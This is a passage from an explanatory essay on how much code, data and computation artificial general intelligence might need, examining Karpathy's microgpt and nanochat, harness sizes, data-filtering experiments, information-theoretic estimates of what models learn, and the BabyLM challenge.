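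Carmack partly agrees with Brooks. He told Lex Fridman that convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models, are "specialized things" and not how the brain works. If he is right, nobody has yet found the general method whose code he expects to be short, and existing networks show only that useful specialised methods can have short code.

Brooks next gave the example of colour, noting that people see a stop sign as red in many kinds of light. A network trained for driving, however, mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, even though speed-limit signs are white. Brooks argued that choosing and labelling more training images to correct such errors would also build in knowledge. He called it "sleight of hand" to count only the knowledge that programmers write into the code.

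This objection also applies to line counts. If a company replaces ten thousand lines of rules with ten million pictures labelled by hand, the program gets shorter, but the project may not get simpler. Language models need fewer labels for most of their training, because the next word in a text serves as the answer. They still depend on the people who wrote the text and the engineers who selected it.

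Brooks also thought the approach was becoming too expensive. Moore's law was slowing, and training already cost more than individuals and most university departments could afford. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Companies have since kept increasing computation by buying far more chips, so the slowdown didn't stop progress as he feared. But if computing power now grows mainly because companies spend more, Sutton's argument can't rely on falling prices alone.

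Brooks concluded that researchers should consider everything a solution requires, including the human ingenuity needed elsewhere. This is a good reason not to assume that short code takes little work, but it doesn't imply that the code will be long.

### Which side do language models support?

Language models do much of what Cyc was meant to do, by a method closer to the one Sutton favours. A general learning procedure and a great deal of computation have produced systems that do thousands of tasks, which seems to support his view. But these systems also depend on human knowledge, which they learn from far more text than Lenat's staff could have typed.

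Sutton does not regard language models as a clear case of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. In his view, a language model learns to imitate what people say and has no real goal, so it gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it acted well.

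He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had described the alternative that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They wanted agents that learn continually from the results of their actions. One example was AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to determine which were valid.

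Sutton's critics can also cite AlphaProof, because it began with human work. Patel replied after the interview that imitation and learning from experience are compatible. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to reach other sources of energy. He noted that AlphaGo was already superhuman despite having learned from people's games, even if AlphaGo Zero was better.

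Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar reply in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. He observed that animals don't start from nothing, since evolution has prepared their brains, and he thought that training on text gives a language model a crude version of this preparation. Sutton's learner would have neither evolution nor text training behind it, unless its designers found another way to prepare it.

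The Chinese company DeepSeek had already combined the two approaches in R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. DeepSeek took a model trained on text and rewarded it for correct answers in areas such as mathematics, without giving it human examples of how to reason. The model's success rate on a set of difficult competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Most of the improvement came from practice, as Sutton would hope, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the practice began.

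If Patel and Karpathy are right, human knowledge will remain important to AGI but will enter as data, so the learning code can stay short. If Sutton is right, that knowledge will eventually matter much less, but existing code lacks a way for a system to keep learning from its own experience. Carmack also lists lifelong learning as a missing piece. Nobody has yet shown a method for it that works at the scale of today's language models, so it is not known whether it will take a page of code or many thousands of lines.

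## How much code do deep-learning systems take?

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), Imagen (Google's 2022 image generator) and AlphaFold were examples of short programs. He said the source code of each was "thousands of lines of code, not even tens of thousands", on top of a big framework.

DeepMind published AlphaFold's code, so outsiders can check it directly. OpenAI never released code for GPT-3, and Google decided not to release Imagen's, but other companies have published code for models similar to GPT-3.

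### What the released code contains

OpenAI released GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, in 2019. One file of about 170 lines defines the whole network. The code that splits text into tokens and generates new text brings the release to roughly 500 lines. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 describes the same architecture with a change to some of the attention layers, so defining GPT-3's network probably didn't take much more code.

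Later models are much larger, but their code has grown far less. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as GPT-2. DeepSeek's code for running the model defines the network in about 800 lines, less than five times as many as GPT-2's code.

AlphaFold is longer. The main file of the version DeepMind released in 2021 has roughly 2,000 lines, and other files handle the geometry of proteins. The full release, which includes code for searching databases of known proteins, has more than 10,000 lines. Carmack's estimate is therefore right for AlphaFold's network but a little low if he meant the whole release. The best available check for Imagen is a version of several thousand lines that the programmer Phil Wang wrote from Google's paper.

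However, these companies mostly released code for running a trained model. OpenAI did not publish the training code for GPT-2, DeepMind did not publish it for AlphaFold, and DeepSeek has published only parts of its training software. Code for running a model can be very short. In 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a program that runs GPT-2 in about 3,000 bytes of C, or 75 lines at 40 bytes each, including about 700 bytes for basic matrix arithmetic. The program still needs GPT-2's weights, which take up about 500 megabytes for the smallest version. A claim that a learning algorithm is short needs evidence from code that also trains the model.

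### microgpt line by line

Andrej Karpathy has written several small programs that train language models. The smallest is microgpt, which he released in February 2026. It trains a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and then generates text with it, using only what comes with the Python language.

Karpathy first announced microgpt as 243 lines, according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (2026), and a day later described it in *microgpt* (2026) as a file of 200 lines. The April 2026 version has 175 lines that aren't blank, or 154 without the opening description and the lines that contain only comments. The counts for each part below follow the same rule as the 154 total. Published counts of larger programs usually include comments and blank lines.

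The first 11 lines mostly download and shuffle a list of 32,033 first names. The program's task is to learn to invent similar names.

The tokenizer takes four lines. It gives each of the 26 letters a number and adds a 27th token that marks the beginning or end of a name. "Emma" becomes six tokens, one for each letter and a marker at each end, so it provides five predictions to train on: the first letter, the three after it, and the end of the name.

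Another 16 lines set the size of the network and create its 4,192 weights, which start out random. Each of the 27 tokens has 16 weights for input and 16 for output, for a total of 864. Each of the 16 possible positions in a name also has 16 weights, which adds 256. The remaining 3,072 are in the two blocks that do most of the computation.

The network itself takes 44 lines. For each token, it looks up the 16 numbers for that token and the 16 for its position, and adds the two lists together. The first block, attention, then combines this list with information from earlier in the name. It multiplies the list by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value, each a new list of numbers. It compares the current query with the key at every position so far, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

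αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d).

Here q is the current query, kₜ is the key at position t, and the sum covers all positions s up to the current one. The product q·kₜ is large when the two lists match well. The block then multiplies the value at each position by that position's share and adds up the results. Microgpt runs four of these calculations side by side, each on lists of four numbers, so d is 4.

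Karpathy's example is the second "m" in "emma". The network might learn a query there that matches the keys of vowels. The earlier "e" would then get a large share of the attention, and information about it would help the network predict the next letter.

The second block expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces any negative ones with zero, and reduces them to 16 again. A final table of weights turns these into 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and an exponential formula like the one above turns the scores into probabilities.

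Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For one prediction it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. An untrained network assigns about equal probability to all 27 tokens, so its loss is close to ln 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is around 2.37. Since e^2.37 is about 10.7, this is about the same loss as guessing among 11 equally likely tokens.

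To reduce the loss, the program has to work out how it would change if each weight increased slightly. Automatic differentiation does this in 38 lines. The program stores every number together with a record of the numbers that produced it and how much each one affected it. Karpathy gives a small example:

a = 2, b = 3, L = a·b + a = 8.

If a increases by 0.001, L increases by 0.004, because a affects L both directly and through a·b. The program finds this factor of 4 by working backwards from L, multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results. One backward pass from the loss gives the corresponding factor, called the gradient, for each of the 4,192 weights.

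The training loop and the optimizer, which decides how far to move each weight, take another 27 lines. The optimizer is a standard one called Adam. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square:

m ← 0.85m + 0.15g, and v ← 0.99v + 0.01g².

It then moves the weight against the gradient by an amount proportional to m/√v, after correcting both averages for starting at zero. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves steadily, while one whose gradients keep switching sign hardly moves. Each step uses one name, so 1,000 steps cover only about 3 per cent of the list. They take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop.

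The last 14 lines generate 20 names. The program starts with the marker, picks a letter at random according to the predicted probabilities, feeds it back in to get the next prediction, and stops when it picks the marker again. Before each pick, it doubles all the scores, so a letter that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. The results include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", and some ordinary names such as "anna".

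Karpathy wrote at the top of the microgpt file, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." About ten lines of pseudocode could easily summarise it. Schmidhuber's estimate is therefore reasonable for a description of a learning algorithm, although microgpt is nothing like the continually self-improving system he had in mind.

### nanoGPT and nanochat

Karpathy had already written *nanoGPT*, a program that trains a real language model. It has roughly 300 lines for the model and another 300 for the training loop, and it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on eight GPUs. Willison (2023) also put it at about 600 lines. *nanoGPT* uses PyTorch for automatic differentiation, so the core code doesn't need to include it. The program is better evidence for Carmack than the code OpenAI released, because it covers training, and it is shorter than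 he claimed.

His later nanochat covers every step of making a small version of ChatGPT. It trains a tokenizer, trains a model on web text and then on example conversations, and can improve the model's answers to school maths problems by reinforcement learning. It also tests the model and provides a web page for talking to it. Karpathy (2025) reported in *nanochat* that the project has 8,304 lines in 44 files, including the web page and documentation. The files contain 333,989 characters, or about 40 per line.

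The cheapest version took four hours to train on eight GPUs and cost about $100. Karpathy said that talking to it was like talking to a kindergartener. It solved 4.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems before reinforcement learning and 7.6 per cent afterwards. A larger version with 1.9 billion weights cost about $800 and outperformed GPT-2, but Karpathy wrote that it fell dramatically short of models like GPT-5.

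A larger model hardly needs more code. In a later version of *nanochat*, the user chooses the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings from that. The user can therefore train a much larger network by changing one number, at least until the model is too large for the single eight-GPU machine Karpathy wrote the program for.

Carmack's estimate for AGI looks fairly generous next to these programs. A 30,000-line program would be more than three times as long as nanochat. If each of his half-dozen missing insights took as much code as all of nanoGPT, they would add only about 3,600 lines. But nobody knows whether the missing insights will take as little code as those researchers have already found.

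### The code around the core

nanochat can be short partly because it uses other people's work. PyTorch does the calculations, and Karpathy thanks the company Hugging Face for the collections of web text and example conversations that it trains on. The same project includes 2,004 lines that do nothing but list the exact outside packages it needs. A company building a leading model also needs software to prepare data, coordinate thousands of chips and set tasks for reinforcement learning.

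The table gives rough sizes. The figures for PyTorch, Megatron-LM and datatrove are orders of magnitude, not exact counts.

| Layer | Example | Approximate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Core code | nanoGPT; nanochat | 600; 8,000 |
| Framework | PyTorch | Millions |
| Distributed training | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 100,000 |
| Data processing | Hugging Face's datatrove | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement-learning environment | A maths problem; a bug in a large program | Under 100; hundreds of thousands |
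| Harness | NanoClaw; OpenClaw | 500 to 4,000; 400,000 |

A distributed-training library divides a model and its data among many chips. The weights of a large model don't fit on one chip, so the library splits individual tables of weights, puts different layers on different chips, or does both. It also exchanges results at every step to keep the chips in sync. Data-processing software extracts text from web pages, removes duplicates and filters out pages of poor quality.

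The size of a reinforcement-learning environment depends on the task. For a school maths problem, it can be little more than the question, the correct answer and a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the correct one. For software repair, the environment must include the software itself and tests that check whether the repair worked. One popular set of repair tasks uses Django, a package for building websites that has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The training environment depends on that code, even though it wasn't written to train AI.

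In this table, nanochat is well under 1 per cent of the total, mostly because PyTorch is so large. That is less than the 5 per cent that Sculley and colleagues suggested in 2015 for the learning code in a mature system. Their best-known diagram shows this code as a small box surrounded by larger ones for tasks such as collecting and checking data, managing machines and monitoring the finished product.

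They didn't think all of the glue code was necessary, though, and suggested that writing a clean version of the learning code could cost less. nanochat takes that approach, leaving out the many options that a general-purpose package would offer. A project can therefore have a large amount of surrounding code because of how it developed rather than because its task requires it.

### How long does a harness need to be?

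Harnesses vary especially widely in length. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and other software. VentureBeat reports that it had nearly 400,000 lines and hundreds of dependencies when Gavriel Cohen examined it. He thought nobody could review that much code for security, and wrote a replacement called NanoClaw with about 500 lines of core logic.

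Karpathy gave a different figure for NanoClaw. After a quick look, he said its core engine had about 4,000 lines (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*). He and VentureBeat may have counted different code as the core, or looked at different versions. NanoClaw also runs on an Anthropic package that provides tools and a loop for using them, so its 500 lines are a short program on top of a larger harness, much as nanoGPT is a short program on top of PyTorch.

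Another small replacement, *nanobot*, had 3,935 lines of code by its developers' count. They put OpenClaw at more than 430,000 lines and called their program 99 per cent smaller. But they counted only nanobot's "core agent functionality", so part of the difference may come from what they left out.

A better test is whether the shorter program works as well. OpenLAIR's *Nano-Claw-Code* describes an attempt to shorten Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The researchers looked at which tools the assistant used to repair bugs from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks. They kept 12 of 42 tools and rewrote the core, which reduced the code from 405,000 lines to about 5,800. They reported similar performance on 50 of the tasks, with a success rate of 57.9 per cent.

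This is some evidence that most of a large harness is unnecessary for a particular job. However, 50 tasks are too few to detect a moderate loss of ability, because with a success rate near 58 per cent, chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points in either direction. The rate also doesn't match a sample of 50, since 29 successes would be exactly 58 per cent, so OpenLAIR may have calculated it from a different number of tasks. The researchers also chose the tools using the same kind of task that they tested on. A universal remote worker would have to do many other kinds of work, and some of the 30 discarded tools might be useful for that.

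A harness can still greatly affect what a model achieves. Suppose a model is working on a puzzle that takes hundreds of moves, and the record of those moves is now too long for it to read at once. One harness drops the oldest moves, so the model keeps repeating experiments. Another has the model write down each rule it discovers and includes those notes in its input at every turn. The same model could fail with the first harness and succeed with the second.

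The better harness could be short, because a few well-chosen rules about what to keep and discard might be enough. But a line count that excludes the harness can omit code that the finished system needs to perform well.

### Is everything else just efficiency?

One way to test Karpathy's claim is to imagine a computer with unlimited speed and memory. If some code is only there for efficiency, a programmer with this computer could remove it and get the same results.

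The claim is mostly right about arithmetic. Karpathy points out that PyTorch calculates gradients by the same method as microgpt, but works on large tables of numbers instead of one number at a time. A programmer who commented on microgpt's page rewrote it with NumPy, a package for such tables, and reported that it ran about 250 times faster. His formulas for the gradients agreed with a direct calculation to about one part in a billion. A GPU version was slower than the NumPy one, because the tables were so small that starting each calculation took longer than doing it. Much of the code for fast arithmetic becomes useful only when the network is large.

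For a large network, however, it is indispensable. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A program that performed ten million operations a second would need

2 × 10^25 / 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 seconds,

or about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. Even ten million a second is optimistic for microgpt. Its minute of training involves very roughly 200 million operations, or about three million a second.

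Making the program 250 times faster would cut its running time from 60 billion years to about 250 million. A single modern GPU that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 1,600 years. Ten thousand of those GPUs would finish in about two months if they could divide the work perfectly. The routines that use a GPU well and the software that coordinates thousands of them therefore make the calculation feasible, though expensive.

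The universal search methods of Levin and Hutter are also short programs that would take far too long to run, but programmers have found a practical way to speed up deep learning. They needed millions of lines of code to do it, though most of that code is not specific to intelligence. A weather model could use many of the same routines for multiplying matrices, which supports Carmack's decision not to count the framework.

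Efficiency also affects which algorithms people discover. A researcher limited to microgpt's slow arithmetic could have written down the right algorithm for a large language model and never found out that it worked. Carmack thinks something similar happened to some ideas from earlier decades.

The claim is less convincing for the rest of the code. Unlimited speed would not help microgpt learn anything about chemistry from a list of first names. The software that collects and filters text and the software that sets a model's tasks both affect what the model learns. Sculley and colleagues called this kind of dependence "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a small change to the data or the settings can alter the behaviour of the whole system.

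Karpathy acknowledges much of this. His post lists the differences between microgpt and a system like ChatGPT, including filtered data, several changes to the network, carefully chosen optimizer settings and further training after the first stage. He says none of them alters the core algorithm, but they are "what makes it actually work at scale". For example, to turn a model that continues documents into a chatbot, developers first train it further on conversations, using the same algorithm.

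The next stage, reinforcement learning, requires a way to score the model's own answers, which microgpt lacks. The additional learning code can be short, and nanochat keeps its main script for this stage in one file. But the scores have to come from a source such as human judges, another model or a program that checks the answer. Microgpt is therefore a complete algorithm for learning to predict text, but it doesn't cover everything that developers now do to a language model.

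Carmack can classify data filters and training environments as part of the curriculum, which he never included in his line count. The harness is harder to classify. If a model needs one only because it can't process enough information at once, more memory and faster chips might make the harness unnecessary. But if the model can't select which information to retain, the harness compensates for something missing from the learning algorithm. Carmack thought in 2022 that existing systems lacked long-term memory. If he solves that problem, some of the work that harnesses now do will move into the core code and count toward his program's length.

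## How much of the ability comes from data and computation?

Microgpt and GPT-3 learn by much the same algorithm, but microgpt can only invent first names, while GPT-3 can translate French and answer questions about history. They differ mainly in size and in the text they learned from. Researchers can measure how much size and text matter by changing them while keeping the code nearly the same.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

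OpenAI came close to doing this between 2019 and 2020. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's architecture, except that in every other attention layer each token draws only on nearby tokens instead of all the earlier ones. OpenAI also doubled the length of text the network could read at once. Most of the other changes were in quantity.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
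| Training text | 40 gigabytes of web pages | 570 gigabytes of web pages, plus books and Wikipedia |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU score) | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| Questions answered correctly (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 29.9% |

BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. In both tests, the models first read a few worked examples as part of their input. OpenAI's main claim for GPT-3 was that it could learn a new task from such examples without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning, and GPT-2 had it only weakly.

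Scale does not explain all of the improvement in translation from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI removed foreign-language pages from GPT-2's training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. About 7 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English.

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. The code that defines the two largest networks differs only in a few numbers. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and the largest got nearly all of them right. Training a network of N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so the largest version used about 13 times as much computation as the second largest.

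Larger networks and more text haven't been enough for every task. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet pointed out that GPT-4.5 solved only about 10 per cent of his first ARC puzzles, even though models had grown enormously since he published them in 2019. People solve more than 95 per cent. A version of OpenAI's o3 reached roughly human level by adapting to each puzzle as it worked. Chollet is probably right to conclude that progress needed a new idea, but that idea was largely a way to use more computation on each puzzle, and the example of R1-Zero suggests that the extra learning code can be short.

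### The same code with different text

The versions of GPT-3 differed in computation but not in data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up the opposite comparison in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and invited other researchers to choose which pages to keep. Each entrant trains a standard network on the chosen pages, using the same code and settings, and tests it on 53 tasks. The competition has five sizes so that groups without much computing power can take part.

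The table shows some of Li and colleagues' own results for networks with seven billion weights. FineWeb-Edu is an existing collection of educational web pages, and DCLM-Baseline is the collection they selected. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Core is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

| Training text | Tokens | MMLU | Core |
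|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 26.3 | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 37.3 | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 50.8 | 48.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline with added code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 57.1 |

The network did slightly better on both measures with 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline than with 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Choosing better pages therefore helped at least as much as doubling both the text and the computation. The last row is a less exact comparison, because Li and colleagues added text and also changed the final stages of training.

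The size of the effect is uncertain. The 12-point difference on MMLU at 140 billion tokens looks large partly because one network was barely better than guessing, and the difference on Core was only 5.4 points. Li and colleagues also say they couldn't do enough repeated runs to measure the effect of chance. To check whether their network had simply seen the exam questions, they deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they had found in the training text and trained again. The score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

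The most important step Li and colleagues took was to filter the data, scoring each page and keeping the best tenth. The filter was a simple classifier trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The examples of good text that worked best were answers to instructions, many written by other language models, and popular explanations from an internet forum. When they used Wikipedia articles as the examples, the Core score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. The filter's code was the same in both cases, so much of the filter's value came from the data it was trained on.

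The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, because the network had to infer how the players might have reached that position. After further training on two new tasks, the networks that had learned from the harder format did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

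Finzi and colleagues also discuss a 2025 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who adjusted the mixture of text during training to favour whichever sources the network was learning from fastest at the time. A network with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way on 125 billion tokens, did better on a set of seven tasks than one trained on the usual mixture. The method adds code only to choose the next batch of text.

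### How much a model takes from its data

These comparisons show that data matters, but they don't measure it in units that one can compare with a program. Prequential coding, the method by which Alice sent Bob labels for a set of pictures, can do that. If a network predicts a piece of text badly when it first meets it and well by the end of training, it must have learned something in between. Finzi and colleagues estimate the amount as

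information learned ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)].

Here zᵢ is the ith piece of training text, Pᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability the network gave it just before training on it, and P_final(zᵢ) is the probability the finished network gives it. Each term is the network's loss on zᵢ just before training on it minus the finished network's loss on zᵢ, in bits. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

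Suppose a small network reads four million tokens, or roughly thirty novels, and that its losses are as follows.

| Part of the text | Average loss per token at first reading | Loss per token of the finished network | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million tokens | 10 bits | 7 bits | 3 million bits |
| Second million | 8 bits | 7 bits | 1 million bits |
| Third million | 7.4 bits | 7 bits | 400,000 bits |
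| Fourth million | 7.1 bits | 7 bits | 100,000 bits |

The total is 4.5 million bits, or about 560 kilobytes, which is nearly half the size of a 30,000-line program (1.2 megabytes). The other 28 million bits needed to encode the text are details that this network still can't predict. The estimate would be small if all the words were shuffled, because the network could learn little beyond how common each word is, and the loss would soon stop falling. It would also be small if the text repeated one sentence forever, because the loss would fall almost at once.

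For a large model, we can use a published formula for how the loss falls. DeepMind's 2022 study of the best size for language models, known as Chinchilla, found that the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text was about 410.7/D^0.28 after D tokens. This is in nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits. Adding up the excess over a trillion tokens gives

(0.28/0.72) × 410.7 × (10^12)^0.72 ≈ 7 × 10^10 nats,

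or about 10^11 bits. That is 12.5 gigabytes, some 10,000 times the size of the 30,000-line program. Epoch AI later reanalysed DeepMind's data and obtained different constants, which give about 9 gigabytes. For the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier worked example, DeepMind's constants give nearly 100 gigabytes. This is only a twentieth of the space that a trillion weights take up, so the size of the weights file greatly exaggerates how much the model has learned.

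These figures are rough because the formula describes the final losses of separate training runs, and we have used it as though it described one continuous run. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't give a strict upper limit on the information in the finished model.

They recommend a slower method, called requential coding, for more reliable estimates. A second network, the teacher, generates training text for the first, the student. The method counts only how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's at each step, rather than every detail of the text. Its estimates are usually several times smaller than those from prequential coding. But even if 12.5 gigabytes is ten times too high, the model has learned about a thousand times as much information as a 30,000-line program contains.

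### When the information comes from computation

Some of this information may not have been in the source of the data. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together in steps. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so the whole rule fits in eight bits.

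Researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked random to them. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the models gradually learned about moving patterns and how they collide. All three rules are eight bits long, but only rule 54 gave the models a lot of structure to store.

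A model with enough computation can sometimes do without this stored knowledge. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to write out the intermediate steps under rule 54. With less computation, these models did worse than the others. Beyond a certain amount, they suddenly did better, and the estimated amount of learned structure dropped sharply. They had probably found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

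Chollet's approach depends on finding short rules like this one, but Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in natural data. The short description of a newspaper archive might be the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, and no computer could run that simulation. A practical system therefore has to store information that would take too much computation to derive.

### Children learn from far fewer words

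The measurements above come from systems that learn very inefficiently. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, when children have heard about 50 million words, they process grammar much as adults do. Seventeen trillion tokens are about 13 trillion words, or roughly 250,000 times as many. If a better algorithm could learn from as few words as a child hears, most of today's training data would be needed only because current algorithms are poor.

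The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much language a program can learn from limited text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited training to about ten passes over the text (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90 per cent of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-2 scored 75 per cent after 100 million.

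GPT-BERT therefore did better than GPT-2 with a tenth of the words. Its main innovation was to combine two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, which takes little extra code. Better text may explain part of its advantage, since its developers replaced two thirds of the standard collection with educational web pages and synthetic text. But the organisers later trained both designs on the standard text with the same limit on repetition. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words averaged 57.3 on language tasks, while GPT-2 trained on 100 million averaged 55.4. This is good evidence that a short change to an algorithm can replace a great deal of data.

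Progress since then has been slower. None of the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT's average on language tasks. Many entrants ordered the text from easy to hard, but changes to the network or the training exercise worked better. Carmack's "life experience curriculum" may need to do more than put simple sentences first.

The 2026 challenge added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on 6 May were 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese, though the English score came from the 100-million-word category. Edman and Fraser later reported in *Qwenfant* (2026) that their entry ranked first in the multilingual category when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They improved the training text by having a large language model summarise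 and translate it. The rules count the words that such a model generates, but not the far larger number it was trained on. The final workshop is due in late October 2026.

### What a hundred million words leave out

Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models were comparable on BLiMP to a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Most of that text may therefore be unnecessary for learning everyday grammar. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, however, even the best BabyLM models scored only in the fifties, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The models also didn't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 notable. The organisers cite earlier research in which the circuits for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

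Small language models do not fully learn even grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Moving the first "is" instead would give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children learn to use the structure of the sentence to choose the right "is", but Bazin and colleagues report that these models do hardly better than chance on tests of this kind. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

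Noam Chomsky has long argued that children can learn language from so little text because they are born with limits on what kinds of grammar they will consider. If he is right, a program that learns from as little text as a child may need those limits in its code, much as animals get innate abilities from their genome. Nobody knows how many lines of code the limits would take. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM hasn't settled the matter, because the failure of present models doesn't prove that every model without innate grammar would fail.

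Children also learn through their other senses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, about 15 times the 68 terabytes of text in the earlier worked example. On this view, children don't learn from less data. But much of what the eyes take in may be of little use for learning. Finzi and colleagues estimated that over 99 per cent of the information in one collection of small pictures was unpredictable detail, and they found more learnable structure in text than in pictures or chess games. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

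Entries to the BabyLM competition have so far shown no benefit from training on pictures as well as text. Choshen and colleagues say that no entry trained on both outperformed the organisers' own models, and the organisers have dropped the separate category for such entries. This is weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because few people entered and the way the organisers supplied the images may have held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling an object while hearing its name.

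Parents respond to what a child says, and in 2025 the organisers let entrants imitate this by using a larger language model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. None of the entries with a teacher did better than the best models trained on text alone. But social teaching could still be important, because these scores are much less informative than the responses of a parent who can see what the child is looking at and trying to say.

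Two other differences make BabyLM models look more efficient than they are. They can train on each sentence about ten times, whereas a child usually hears it once. Their text is also more orderly than speech. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 19 per cent of GPT-BERT's original training text was transcribed speech, and about 10 per cent was speech directed at children. But making the text more like what children hear doesn't consistently improve the models. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that language models and children learn in different ways, which leaves open the possibility that a much more efficient algorithm exists.

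### A short learner can produce a long description

Suppose someone finds an algorithm that learns language from 50 million words. Compressed to two bits per character, those words would take up about 70 megabytes. The algorithm and the text are enough to reproduce the trained system, so its description need not be longer than the two together. Seventy megabytes is far less than the data used today, but it is still nearly 60 times the size of a 30,000-line program.

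The learner could retain even less. The psychologists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of a language takes up about 1.5 megabytes, most of it for the meanings of words. If that is roughly right, knowing English takes about as much information as Carmack's program contains. A complete description of a system that could speak well but knew little else might therefore be only a few megabytes long.

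Carmack's universal remote worker would need to know far more than a language, including tax rules, the side effects of medicines and how particular software behaves. Much of this is arbitrary, and no algorithm can deduce arbitrary facts, such as that the French word for "dog" is "chien". A better learner might need to see the word once instead of a hundred times, but it would still have to see it. The system could keep its own memory small by looking up facts when it needs them, but then it would depend on a large library, like the knowledge base in the proposal attributed to Chollet.

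Better algorithms can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data and computation that a system needs, but they can't reduce the data below the amount of arbitrary knowledge that its work requires. The learning algorithm for AGI may still fit into 30,000 lines or fewer, but a complete description of what the trained system knows would almost certainly be much longer.

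## Does short code mean that one person could write it?

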